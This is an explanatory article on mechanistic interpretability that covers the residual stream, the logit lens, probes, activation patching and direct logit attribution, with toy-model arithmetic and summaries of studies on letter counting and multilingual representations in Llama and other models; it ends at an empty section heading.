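# What layer-wise decoding of language models leaves out, and how heads, MLPs and their mechanisms are found

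## What is inside a transformer layer, and what does decoding a layer read?

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing a set of vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes the vectors a little. Layer-wise decoding takes the vector after an intermediate layer and converts it into scores over the model's vocabulary, which gives a ranked list of words. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, contrasts this field with behavioural testing, which treats the model as a black box.

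Suppose a model sees a few pairs such as "Italy → rome" and then receives "France". To answer "paris", it has to find the capital city and write its name in lower case. This task comes from *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, by Yang, Li and colleagues (2025). Layer-wise decoding might show that "Paris", with an uppercase "P", ranks high halfway through the layers. How much we can learn from this depends on what a layer contains.

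### Tokens and the residual stream

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Different models split text differently. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). An embedding matrix gives each token a starting vector. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

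From then on the model keeps one vector for each token position and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. A layer never replaces it. The layer computes two further vectors of the same length and adds them on:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + A_l + F_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $l$, $A_l$ is the output of the layer's attention block, and $F_l$ is the output of its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which many papers call the feed-forward network. Yang and colleagues write the update this way, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) has the same equation in nearly the same notation. Attention reads $h_{l-1}$, and then the MLP reads $h_{l-1} + A_l$, which includes the attention output of the same layer.

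Applying the equation to every layer in turn gives the stream at the top of a model with $L$ layers:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (A_l + F_l)$$

The final vector is the embedding plus everything that the blocks have added to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) built an influential account of transformers on this fact. It treats the residual stream as a shared channel that the parts of the model read from, by multiplying the stream's vector by a learned matrix, and write to, by adding a vector to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that, in a standard transformer, components in different layers or at different positions can affect one another only through the residual stream.

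The residual stream is a sum, but it is not a linear function of the input, because each term depends nonlinearly on the terms before it. If a researcher subtracts an early term from the final vector, the later terms still reflect that term's influence, so the result differs from what the model would have computed without the early component.

Normalisation also changes what each block reads, though the addition remains exact. Before a block reads the stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. For any one input, the rescaling amounts to dividing by a single number, so Barez and colleagues, like most of this literature, leave it out of their equations.

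### Attention heads and MLP neurons

Both blocks break down further, and both break down into sums.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head is the part of the model that carries information from one position to another. At position $t$ it computes a weight for the position itself and for every earlier one. Later positions are out of reach, because the architecture masks them. To get the weights, the head multiplies the stream at $t$ by a query matrix and the stream at each available position $t'$ by a key matrix, takes the dot product of the two results, divides by a constant, and turns the numbers into positive weights $a_{t,t'}$ that sum to one. It then collects a weighted mixture of what stands at those positions:

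$$A_l^{r} = W_O^{r} \sum_{t' \le t} a^{r}_{t,t'} \, W_V^{r} \, h_{l-1}^{(t')}$$

The superscript $r$ numbers the heads. The value matrix $W_V^r$ selects what the head takes from each position, and the output matrix $W_O^r$ maps the result back to the full length of the residual stream. (Researchers who study a single head usually multiply these matrices together in pairs, as its QK and OV circuits.) The output of the whole block is

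$$A_l = \sum_{r} A_l^{r}$$

Many descriptions instead have the model join the outputs of all heads end to end and multiply the resulting vector by one large matrix, as in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*. This is exactly the same calculation, because the large matrix can be split into one slice per head, which turns the product into a sum with one term per head.

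The MLP works on each position separately and moves nothing between positions. In its classic form it computes

$$F_l = W_2 \, \sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $x$ is the stream after attention, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are learned constants, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as the rectifier, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The vector between the two matrices is usually much longer than the residual stream, and each of its entries is a neuron. Write $k_i$ for row $i$ of $W_1$ and $v_i$ for column $i$ of $W_2$. The formula then becomes

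$$F_l = \sum_i n_i v_i + b_2, \qquad n_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x + b_{1,i})$$

A neuron's activation $n_i$ comes from comparing the stream with its reading vector $k_i$, and the neuron adds $n_i v_i$ to the stream, where $v_i$ is its output vector. Since $v_i$ is fixed after training, the prompt affects only how much of it is added. The direction of a head's output, however, changes with the content of the positions it attends to.

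Newer models use variants of this MLP. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) gives the formula for the gated MLP in Llama-type models, where the activation is a product, $n_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$, with two reading vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ instead of one. The output vector $v_i$ is still fixed, but the activation can now be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of $v_i$. Barez and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few of many MLPs for each token. The output is still a weighted sum of the neurons' output vectors, with the router's weights as extra factors.

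This description is partly an assumption for the best-known commercial systems. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) lists GPT, Gemini and Claude as models of this standard type, but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour between heads and MLPs. Attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform what is already at a position and retrieve facts. This is only a tendency, and the role of a particular head or MLP can't be inferred from it. From here on, "component" means an attention head, an MLP block or a single MLP neuron. A model with 30 layers, each with 30 heads and 10,000 MLP neurons, adds 300,900 separate vectors to the residual stream at every position before it makes a prediction.

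### The unembedding matrix and the logit lens

The model predicts the next token by normalising the last vector, $h_L$, and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The model does this at every position, but only the result at the last position determines how the text continues. To generate more than one token, the model appends the new token to the text and runs again.

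The logit lens applies the same operation too early. Take the stream after any layer $l$, normalise it as if it were the final one, multiply by the same matrix, and rank the tokens by score:

$$\text{scores}_l = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the technique in an August 2020 post on GPT-2. Decoding that model's middle layers gave sensible guesses at the next token, and the guesses got closer to the final prediction in later layers. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) gives the formula in this form and adapts the software to newer models such as Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5.

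People often describe the result as what the model would predict if it stopped at layer $l$. This description is exact because the final stream equals $h_l$ plus the outputs of all later layers, and the lens sets those outputs to zero.

The logit lens need not produce anything legible. A model could compute the same function as GPT-2 but store its intermediate results in rotated coordinates at every layer. It would predict just as well, but the logit lens would return gibberish until the very end. Real models add to a common vector and never rewrite it, which makes it more likely that all layers use the same coordinates but doesn't ensure a good match. Barez and colleagues say the technique's main weakness is its assumption that a middle layer already has the format that the output matrix is trained to decode. The predictions it gives for early layers tend to be diffuse. Decoders developed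 since then, such as the tuned lens, learn a correction for each layer.

The formula for the lens also differs between papers, so a reader comparing results should check which one applies. Barez and colleagues give the formula without the normalisation. Yang and colleagues subtract a mean from the stream and divide by a factor derived from the size of the stream in the final layer. Dividing all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so that factor doesn't affect a ranking. The subtraction can change the order, and so can the learned weights in the usual normalisation step.

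The lens always returns a list of tokens. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues held for thirteen philosophy graduate students, one participant gave Llama-3.1-8B the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer ranked "co" first, presumably the beginning of "copilot". So a strong candidate can disappear from the ranking before the final layer, and an answer can appear as only a fragment of a word. An idea with no single token may be hard to recognise in the list.

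A probe is a separate classifier, often linear, that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict a labeled property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. The logit lens uses the model's own output matrix, so it needs no training or labels, but its output is limited to tokens. Researchers can train a probe for any property they can label.

### A model with two layers and three tokens

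A toy model makes the arithmetic visible. Its vocabulary is "France", "Paris" and "paris", its residual stream has two coordinates, and it has two layers with one head each. It can do nothing except turn "France" into "paris", so it needs no example pairs. The rows of its unembedding matrix are

- France: $(-1, 0)$
- Paris: $(1, -1)$
- paris: $(1, 1)$

The first coordinate thus separates the country (negative) from the capital city (positive), and the second separates the uppercase letter (negative) from the lowercase one (positive). The components read the stream without normalisation, which keeps the numbers simple. Before the unembedding, the model divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared coordinates).

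The prompt is the single token "France", whose embedding is $h_0 = (-1, 0)$. With only one position to attend to, the head in layer 1 gives it a weight of one and adds $A_1 = (0, -1)$. The MLP now reads $(-1, -1)$. One of its neurons has the reading vector $(-3, 0)$ and so an activation of 3; its output vector is $(1, 0)$, and it adds $(3, 0)$. Another neuron has the reading vector $(1, 0)$. Its dot product with the stream is −1, the rectifier sets that to zero, and the neuron adds nothing. So

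$$h_1 = (-1, 0) + (0, -1) + (3, 0) = (2, -1)$$

In layer 2, the head adds $(1, 0)$, which brings the stream to $(3, -1)$. The layer's only neuron has the reading vector $(1, 0)$ and the output vector $(0, 1)$. Its activation is 3, so it adds $(0, 3)$, and the model ends with $h_2 = (3, 2)$.

The logit lens gives these scores, with the probability of the top token in the last column:

| Stream | France | Paris | paris | Top token |
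|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_0 = (-1, 0)$ | 1.41 | −1.41 | −1.41 | France (89%) |
| $h_1 = (2, -1)$ | −1.26 | 1.90 | 0.63 | Paris (75%) |
| $h_2 = (3, 2)$ | −1.18 | 0.39 | 1.96 | paris (80%) |

The second row, for example, comes from dividing $(2, -1)$ by 1.58. Before the division, the vector's dot products with the three rows of the unembedding matrix are −2, 3 and 1; afterwards they are −1.26, 1.90 and 0.63. From top to bottom, the table has the country first, then its capital, then the capital in lower case.

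### Subtasks, and three questions about them

The toy model passes through an intermediate answer because its weights were chosen to make it do so. Whether a trained model does the same has to be tested, and the test requires a definition of what counts as an intermediate answer.

Yang and colleagues consider tasks that apply two functions in sequence, so the correct output for an input $x$ is $y = s_2(s_1(x))$. In the running example, $s_1$ maps a country to its capital and $s_2$ puts a word in lower case. Each function is a subtask that can also be applied to the input directly. $s_1(\text{France})$ is "Paris" and $s_2(\text{France})$ is "france", while the complete task gives "paris". The prompt contains five example pairs of input and final output, followed by the new input. It contains no intermediate results, so if "Paris" appears in a middle layer, the model has not copied it from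 the examples.

The definition puts the steps of the task in order, but the model may follow a different order. It could retrieve "Paris" and then change the first letter to lower case. It could also start with lower case and then retrieve the capital city in that form, or map "France" directly to "paris" if the lower-case spelling was common enough in its web training data. Yang and colleagues therefore track "Paris" and "france" alongside the final answer.

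Layer-wise decoding measures the depth at which the result of such a subtask becomes readable, which depends on the position the researcher decodes and the cut-off they use. Researchers usually decode the last position, but the lens works at any. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, decoding the stream at the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20. Barez and colleagues show why the cut-off matters with a twelve-layer model that has to continue the sequence A B C A B. The token C may enter the top twenty at layer 6 but reach first place only at layer 12, so the cut-off determines whether the answer counts as readable halfway through the model or only at the end.

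A localisation answers a separate question, which components produce the result. It is a claim that the behaviour depends on certain heads or neurons and not on the rest. In the toy model, the −3 neuron in layer 1 turns the country into the capital, and we can see this only because every weight is written out. A real model has hundreds of thousands of candidates, spread over positions as well as layers. An MLP might retrieve the capital at the position of "France", and a head might then carry it to the end of the prompt. Or a head might first carry the country to the last position, where an MLP retrieves the capital.

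To explain the mechanism, we need to know what each component reads, what it computes from that, and what it writes, not just which components are involved. The toy neuron responds to a negative first coordinate, in proportion to the coordinate's size, and pushes that coordinate in the positive direction. From this we can predict that it would do the same for any other country with a negative first coordinate, whatever its capital. A neuron in a trained model that responded only to France would need a different explanation, even if it added exactly the same vector on this prompt.

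## Why can a decoded layer not reveal the mechanism inside it?

A decoder receives one vector, the residual stream $h_l$ after a layer. That vector is a sum, and a sum keeps no record of its terms. Suppose a layer raises the score of "Paris" by 4. One head may have written the whole +4. Or two heads may have written +3 each while the MLP wrote −2. If the totals also agree in every other direction, the stream is the same vector in both cases, so any decoder returns the same result for both. In symbols, let $c_1, c_2, \dots$ be the outputs of the layer's components in one case and $c'_1, c'_2, \dots$ their outputs in the other. Then for every decoder $D$

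$$\sum_i c_i = \sum_i c'_i \;\Rightarrow\; D\Big(h_{l-1} + \sum_i c_i\Big) = D\Big(h_{l-1} + \sum_i c'_i\Big)$$

The two cases come apart when a researcher removes something. Without the head that wrote +4, the whole gain disappears. Without one of the two +3 heads, a gain of 1 remains, and without the MLP the gain rises from 4 to 6. (This assumes that the other components go on writing what they wrote before, which in a real model they often don't.)

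The stream at a given layer is a sum, and its separate terms are lost when they are added together, before any decoding. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that the unembedding matrix of Llama-2-70B, a Meta model from 2023, has full rank. The model's 32,000 token scores therefore determine all 8,192 coordinates of the normalised stream. The top few tokens carry much less information, but even the complete list of scores cannot restore the terms of the sum.

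We usually can't recover the neurons' activations from a layer's total output, even though each neuron always writes along the same output vector. A layer with 10,000 neurons and a stream of 1,600 numbers gives 1,600 equations for 10,000 unknowns, before counting the heads. The solutions fill a space of at least 8,400 dimensions. A rectifier rules out negative activations, which excludes some of these solutions but usually leaves many.

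A researcher who has the weights and the residual stream at every position before the layer can still recover the terms by running the layer again and recording what each head and neuron adds. A particular model may never arrive at the same vector in two ways, but the researcher is still reading the components directly and does not need the decoded layer.

### Decoding before and after each block

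We can also decode the residual stream between the attention block and the MLP, and subtracting neighbouring vectors gives their exact outputs, $A_l$ and $F_l$. These outputs distinguish the two cases above. In one, attention added 4 and the MLP added nothing; in the other, attention added 6 and the MLP subtracted 2.

Decoding still doesn't show what happens inside a block. The +6 may come from two heads with +3 each, from a single head with +6, or from one head with +9 and another with −3. The MLP's −2 may come from one neuron, or from thousands whose outputs nearly cancel.

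The subtraction also has to come before the decoding. The logit lens normalises each state separately, so the difference between two readings reflects both the block's output and a change of scale. In the two-layer model that turns "France" into "paris", layer 2 lowers the raw score of "France" from −2 to −3. But the lens score rises slightly, from −1.26 to −1.18, because the residual stream vector has grown longer and normalisation scales it down more.

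### Information that no later component reads

A decoder can also find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation may hold "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later layers never access.

In the two-layer model, the stream after layer 1 is $(2, -1)$, and the logit lens ranks "Paris" first. "Paris" beats "paris" only because the second coordinate, which separates uppercase from lowercase, is negative. The neuron in layer 2 reads only the first coordinate. Suppose the head in layer 2 does the same. If we set the second coordinate to zero after layer 1, the lens gives "Paris" and "paris" equal scores, but layer 2 still adds exactly what it added before. The model ends at $(3, 3)$, with 84% on "paris" instead of 80%. Layer 2 therefore uses the information about the capital city but not the uppercase information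 that put "Paris" first under the lens.

Setting a coordinate to zero is a simple case of amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe as a test of whether a model uses what a probe has found. The researcher trains a linear probe for a property, takes the probe's direction $w$, and subtracts the part of the stream that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

The model then continues from $\tilde{h}$. If its performance drops, the removed information probably mattered, although the subtraction may have damaged other properties too. If performance doesn't drop, this is weaker evidence that the information didn't matter, because the model may have a second copy of it or reach the answer by another path.

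A better decoder does not solve these problems, and a more powerful one can make them worse, because a flexible probe may compute the property itself from other features of the stream. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm that the network did not run. Researchers can guard against this by training the same probe on random labels and comparing its accuracy on the real and random labels. This tests whether the probe has found real structure in the stream, but not whether the model uses it.

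Yang and colleagues use the logit lens to examine their claim that models carry out subtasks one after another. If a middle layer decodes to "Paris", the capital is readable there, but only an intervention can show whether later layers use it for the next subtask.

### Letters that models encode but miscount

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, studied a task where the right answer seems to be present inside the model but doesn't reach the output. They gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. They tested twelve models with 2 to 9 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Gemma 2 in two sizes, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

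Each model received the same 10,000 prompts, balanced between the correct answers 1, 2 and 3, so random guessing scores about 33%. The base models scored close to that, and the instruction-tuned ones reached around 40%. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma answered "1" almost regardless of the word, while Llama spread its answers roughly evenly over the three counts.

Datta and colleagues got a different result with linear probes, which they trained for each letter and each layer to predict the letter's count from the residual stream. On words absent from the training data, the probes' accuracy at the last token exceeded 80% in most layers of every model, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

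In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's accuracy was above 90% for single tokens in the first layers and above 80% at the end of the word, but it stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. So the model loses part of the information on the way to the last position. Keeping test words out of the training data prevents the probe from memorising them, but it might still rely on something that correlates with the count, such as the length of the word.

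To find where the answer goes wrong, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens before each attention block, before each MLP and after the final layer. They measured the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

on about 100 prompts that the model had answered wrongly, and called any growth in the gap suppression of the correct answer. In percentage points of probability, the average contributions near the end of two of the models were:

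| Block | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, last layer but one | 4 | negligible |
| Attention, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| MLP, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues hold the last MLPs mainly responsible. Their figures support this for Llama, but in Qwen the final attention block contributes slightly more than the final MLP (9 points against 8). These add up to 17 points, yet they report that Qwen's last layer as a whole raises the probability of its favoured answer by about 30. The two totals may measure different things, since a favoured answer can also take probability from other wrong answers. The results varied widely between prompts.

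"Suppression" is a strong word for what this method measures. The gap between the wrong answer and the correct one grows whenever the wrong answer gains probability, even if the correct one's raw score also rises. The gap must also be positive by the end, because the sample consists of wrong answers. The lens shows where the wrong answer pulls ahead, which is mostly at the last layer in these two models, but it can't establish that a component there lowers the correct count's score.

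Activation patching could establish this, but here it gives only limited support. Datta and colleagues altered the word, the letter or both in the prompt, then copied activations from the original run into the altered one. They measured the logit difference, here the score of the correct count minus the mean score of its two strongest rivals. Altering the prompt lowers this difference, and they calculated what percentage of the loss each copied activation restored. A negative value means that the original activation makes the correct answer less likely. One attention head in Qwen2.5-3B, which they place in the final layer, scored −10% to −15%, consistent with the lens result for that layer's attention. They found no head that clearly carries the count to the end of the prompt, only weak effects of under 5% scattered over many layers. They also used a different sample for patching, because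 they included only prompts where the correct count already scored above the average of its rivals.

The larger models and the instruction-tuned versions had much the same profile. But all twelve models date from 2024 and had to answer in a single token, so we can't infer from the experiment how current models count when they can spell the word out first.

### Information that no token expresses

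A component can use any direction in the residual stream, even one that matches no word in the vocabulary. If a head depends on which language the answer should be in, the stream can carry that information without raising the score of any particular word.

Evidence for this comes from a dispute over whether multilingual models "think in English". Wendler and colleagues asked what happens inside Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English, when neither the question nor the answer is in English. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave "fleur" ("flower"). They chose 139 single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so they could read the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation directly from the logit lens.

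In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. Then the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the 70-billion-parameter version, which has 80 layers, English led from layer 41 to layer 70. The same pattern appeared when the model filled a gap in a sentence, but it was weaker when the model only repeated a word. When the repeated word was Chinese, the probabilities of the two languages rose together.

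Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because of the training data. They reject the idea that the model translates into English, works out the answer there and translates back. They measured how closely the direction of the stream matches the rows of the unembedding matrix, compared with how closely those rows match one another. The value stayed around 20% up to layer 70 and then rose to about 30%, just as Chinese replaced English in the decoded output. So most of the vector in the middle layers lies in directions that have little effect on the next token.

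Their measure shows that there is room for other information in the stream, without identifying any of it. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, identified one such piece with activation patching. They ran the 32-layer version of Llama-2 on two prompts, one asking for the German word for "book" in Italian and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They then replaced the stream at the last position of the lemon prompt with the stream from the book prompt, one layer at a time. Over 200 such pairs of prompts, the typical result depended on the layer:

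| Layer of the replacement | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

By layer 12, the last position already specifies the language of the answer, and later layers use that information. But the logit lens still gives a nearly uniform distribution over tokens at that layer.

A better decoder does help in this case. A researcher who suspects that the stream specifies the output language can train a probe to read it, but has to think of that property first. The tuned lens would be a poor choice here because, as Wendler and colleagues explain, it is trained to match the final prediction and so would tend to replace the English word with the Chinese one. Other decoders have the model itself describe an activation in words, so they aren't limited to single tokens. But Barez and colleagues warn that some of these decoders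 may reconstruct the prompt and infer a plausible description from that.

### Results that arrive from elsewhere

In the same experiment, the concept changes from "lemon" to "book" at about layer 16. To test whether the model identifies the concept at that depth, Dumas and colleagues replaced the stream at the position of the word to be translated instead of at the end of the prompt. They replaced it from a chosen layer upwards, and the model answered "book" in Chinese as long as they started no later than layer 15. The concept therefore reaches the last position from the word's own position, mostly between layers 16 and 20. A decoder at the end of the prompt shows when the concept arrives there, but the model may have identified it earlier and at another position.

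Layers can mislead in a similar way even at a single position. Suppose "France" has a score of 6 and a component in layer 5 raises "Paris" from 0 to 4, so "France" still leads. If a component in layer 20 then lowers "France" to 3, "Paris" ranks first, although layer 20 added nothing to the score of "Paris".

Decoding every position and following raw scores instead of ranks reduce both problems. With a good decoder, we might find the concept at the word's position several layers before it appears at the end of the prompt. But we would still need to examine what the heads read and write to know whether a head copied the concept to the last position or the model computed it there afresh from the same words.

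### Different algorithms with the same answer

Two models can give identical answers by different methods, as the rival accounts of how models add numbers illustrate. Dumas and colleagues faced this problem with translation. One hypothesis is that the model represents a concept separately from any language and then expresses it in the required language, which takes one procedure per output language. The other is that concept and language are inseparable, so the model needs a procedure for every pair of input and output languages, such as French to Chinese or German to Italian. For ten languages, the first hypothesis requires 10 procedures and the second requires 90. Both predict correct translations and fit all the patching results so far.

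To separate them, Dumas and colleagues looked for an intervention that should work under only one. They took the stream at the word's position from five prompts about the same concept, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages, and inserted the average into a prompt for translation from French to Chinese. If the representation of concept $C$ in language $i$ is a sum $z_C + z_i$, the average over $k$ languages is

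$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (z_C + z_i) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

The concept stays the same, and only the language part becomes a mixture. But a procedure built for French words should have trouble with a mixture of five other languages.

The average raised the probability of the correct Chinese word above what a single source prompt gave. Averaging over prompts that all used the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so averaging alone doesn't explain the improvement. The probability also rose in five other models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. This is good evidence that simple concepts have a representation shared across languages. Dumas and colleagues tested mainly words for things that can be pictured, and they leave open how models handle a word like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no ready equivalent in other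 languages.

A better decoder can distinguish two algorithms only if they produce different intermediate results and the decoder tracks more than the final answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracks how the correct answer to maths problems rises in the logit lens ranking in different languages. The curves look much alike, and the paper infers that the underlying computation follows the same progression in every language. But different computations that finish at similar depths would produce similar curves too.

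### Is the shared representation English?

The averaging test is evidence against separate procedures for each pair of languages, but it does not settle the dispute over whether Llama-2 uses English as an intermediate step. If Llama-2 converted every word into its English equivalent, the representations of all five prompts would contain that equivalent, and averaging them would preserve it just as well.

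*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) combines decoding with patching interventions on the same prompts. For decoding, it adds up the probability that the logit lens assigns to all tokens in a given script. When the target language is Norwegian Nynorsk, the share of Latin script stays near 0.50 up to layer 15 and reaches 0.94 by layer 19. English function words rise from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fall to 0.03. When the target is Russian, Cyrillic stays at or below 0.10 up to layer 23, then rises to 0.97. Patching gives mostly the same onsets, layer 16 for English and Latin script and layer 24 for the others. The paper concludes that the model first defaults to English and Latin script and shifts to other scripts later. Because the two methods mostly agree, the lens alone is unlikely to have produced this default.

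The default need not be English words, however. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, had models rewrite words from one script in another. When Llama-2-13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the script of Hindi, its upper layers decoded to "ka", "adu" and "va", which are pieces of "kaduva", the Malayalam word in Latin letters. Llama-3.1-8B also passed through Latin spellings on the way to Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek. The vocabulary may explain part of this. Gurgurov and colleagues note that newer models such as Llama 3 split Devanagari characters into fragments that are hard to recognise under the lens, while Latin syllables remain legible.

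For that reason, Gurgurov and colleagues' patching results carry more weight. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 50 pairs of Hindi prompts that differed only in script, and copied the output of one head at a time from one run to the other. Five heads in the later layers stood out as promoting Devanagari. Replacing the outputs of all five throughout generation switched every answer from Latin script to Devanagari, while replacing them for only the first token switched 36% of answers. Smaller subsets of the five failed to switch the script, and so did five randomly chosen heads. For the switch from Devanagari to Latin, they found no comparable group, only small contributions from many heads. This is consistent with a model that writes Latin script by default and needs a specific mechanism to switch away from it. The logit lens had shown the Latin spellings in the upper layers, but not that five heads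 control the switch.

These results support a shared intermediate representation close to English and to Latin script, but not the stronger idea that a model translates the prompt into English and reasons in English sentences. How close the representation is to English also seems to depend on the model. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of the written reasoning that three models produce before they answer. Qwen-3 shifted towards English in earlier layers than Swallow and CAT-Thinking did. Swallow and CAT-Thinking followed similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow moved towards English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it.

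## How much more does decoding each head and MLP separately show?

Once a layer has added its components' outputs together, no decoder can separate them. The remedy is to decode each output before the addition. Direct logit attribution does this for all of a model's components at once. It splits an answer's final score into one number per component, and these numbers add up to that score.

### One term per component

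Researchers usually apply the method to a logit difference, the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one. A component that raises every score equally doesn't change any token's probability, and its effect cancels in the subtraction. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues show in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) that the logit difference is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

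Let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be the rows of the unembedding matrix for the correct and the wrong token, $g$ the learned weights of the final normalisation, and $s$ the number by which it divides the stream. Then the logit difference is

$$\Delta = (u_a - u_b) \cdot \frac{g \odot h_L}{s}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The weights $g$ can move over to the unembedding rows, which gives a single direction $d = g \odot (u_a - u_b)$. Since $h_L$ is the embedding $h_0$ plus the outputs $c_i$ of all components,

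$$\Delta = \frac{d \cdot h_0}{s} + \sum_i \frac{d \cdot c_i}{s}$$

Each component thus contributes its output, projected on the difference of the two unembedding vectors and divided by the scale. (Constant vectors such as the MLP's $b_2$ get terms of their own. Where the normalisation also subtracts a mean, the same subtraction applies to every term.)

Suppose an MLP's output has a projection of 3 on $d$ and the scale $s$ is 2. The MLP contributes 3/2 = 1.5, which multiplies the odds of the correct token against the wrong one by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. Because the MLP's output is a sum over neurons, the 1.5 can be split further. A neuron with activation $n_i$ and output vector $v_i$ contributes $n_i (d \cdot v_i)/s$. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector with a projection of 2.5 would contribute 2.5, and one with an activation of 4 and a projection of −0.5 would contribute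 −1. If the other neurons contribute nothing, these two add up to the MLP's 1.5.

The logit lens, by comparison, decodes the partial sums of the same series. In the toy model that turns "France" into "paris", the final stream is $(3, 2)$ and the scale is 2.55. The contributions depend on which wrong token we choose:

| Component | "paris" against "Paris" | "paris" against "France" |
|---|---|---|
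| Embedding | 0 | −0.78 |
| Head, layer 1 | −0.78 | −0.39 |
| Active neuron, layer 1 | 0 | 2.35 |
| Head, layer 2 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Neuron, layer 2 | 2.35 | 1.18 |
| Total | 1.57 | 3.14 |

Against "France", the neuron in layer 1 is the largest contributor, but against "Paris" it scores zero, because both spellings name the capital.

Decoding each head and MLP separately quickly shows how much attention and the MLPs each contribute to a trained model's answer. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) applied this method to small transformers trained on arithmetic. On modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, the MLPs supplied 88% to 99% of the correct answer's score. On another task, add-7, attention supplied about 60% in models with a mixture of experts.

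### The fixed scale

Those small transformers had no normalisation, so the split was exact. In ordinary models the scale $s$ depends on every component, but direct logit attribution holds it fixed. Suppose the projections of all components add up to 8 and $s$ is 2, so the logit difference is 4. Direct logit attribution gives an MLP with a projection of 3 a contribution of 3/2 = 1.5. Removing that MLP leaves a total projection of 5, but it also shortens the stream. If $s$ falls to 1.9 as a result, the new logit difference is 5/1.9 ≈ 2.63, so the actual drop is 1.37.

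The error can be much larger than this. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) subtracted each attention head's output from the final stream of a GPT-2 model, normalised again, and compared the resulting change in the model's output with that head's attribution. The attribution differed from the true effect by 49% on average (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a version of the model without normalisation, the attribution and the true effect matched exactly.

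Chlenski and colleagues found a smaller error for a different intervention. They deleted one sentence at a time from the prompts of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models and split the resulting change in the log-odds into a part due to the changed scale and a part due to the changed stream. The first part was 6% to 16% of the size of the second, and the two had opposite signs in about half of all cases. One likely reason for the gap is that many heads hardly write along $d$. Removing such a head still changes the scale, so the error is large relative to the head's tiny direct effect.

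The fixed scale doesn't affect how components rank for a single prediction, so *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) rates it as the least serious error for heads in early layers.

### Tokens that a neuron promotes

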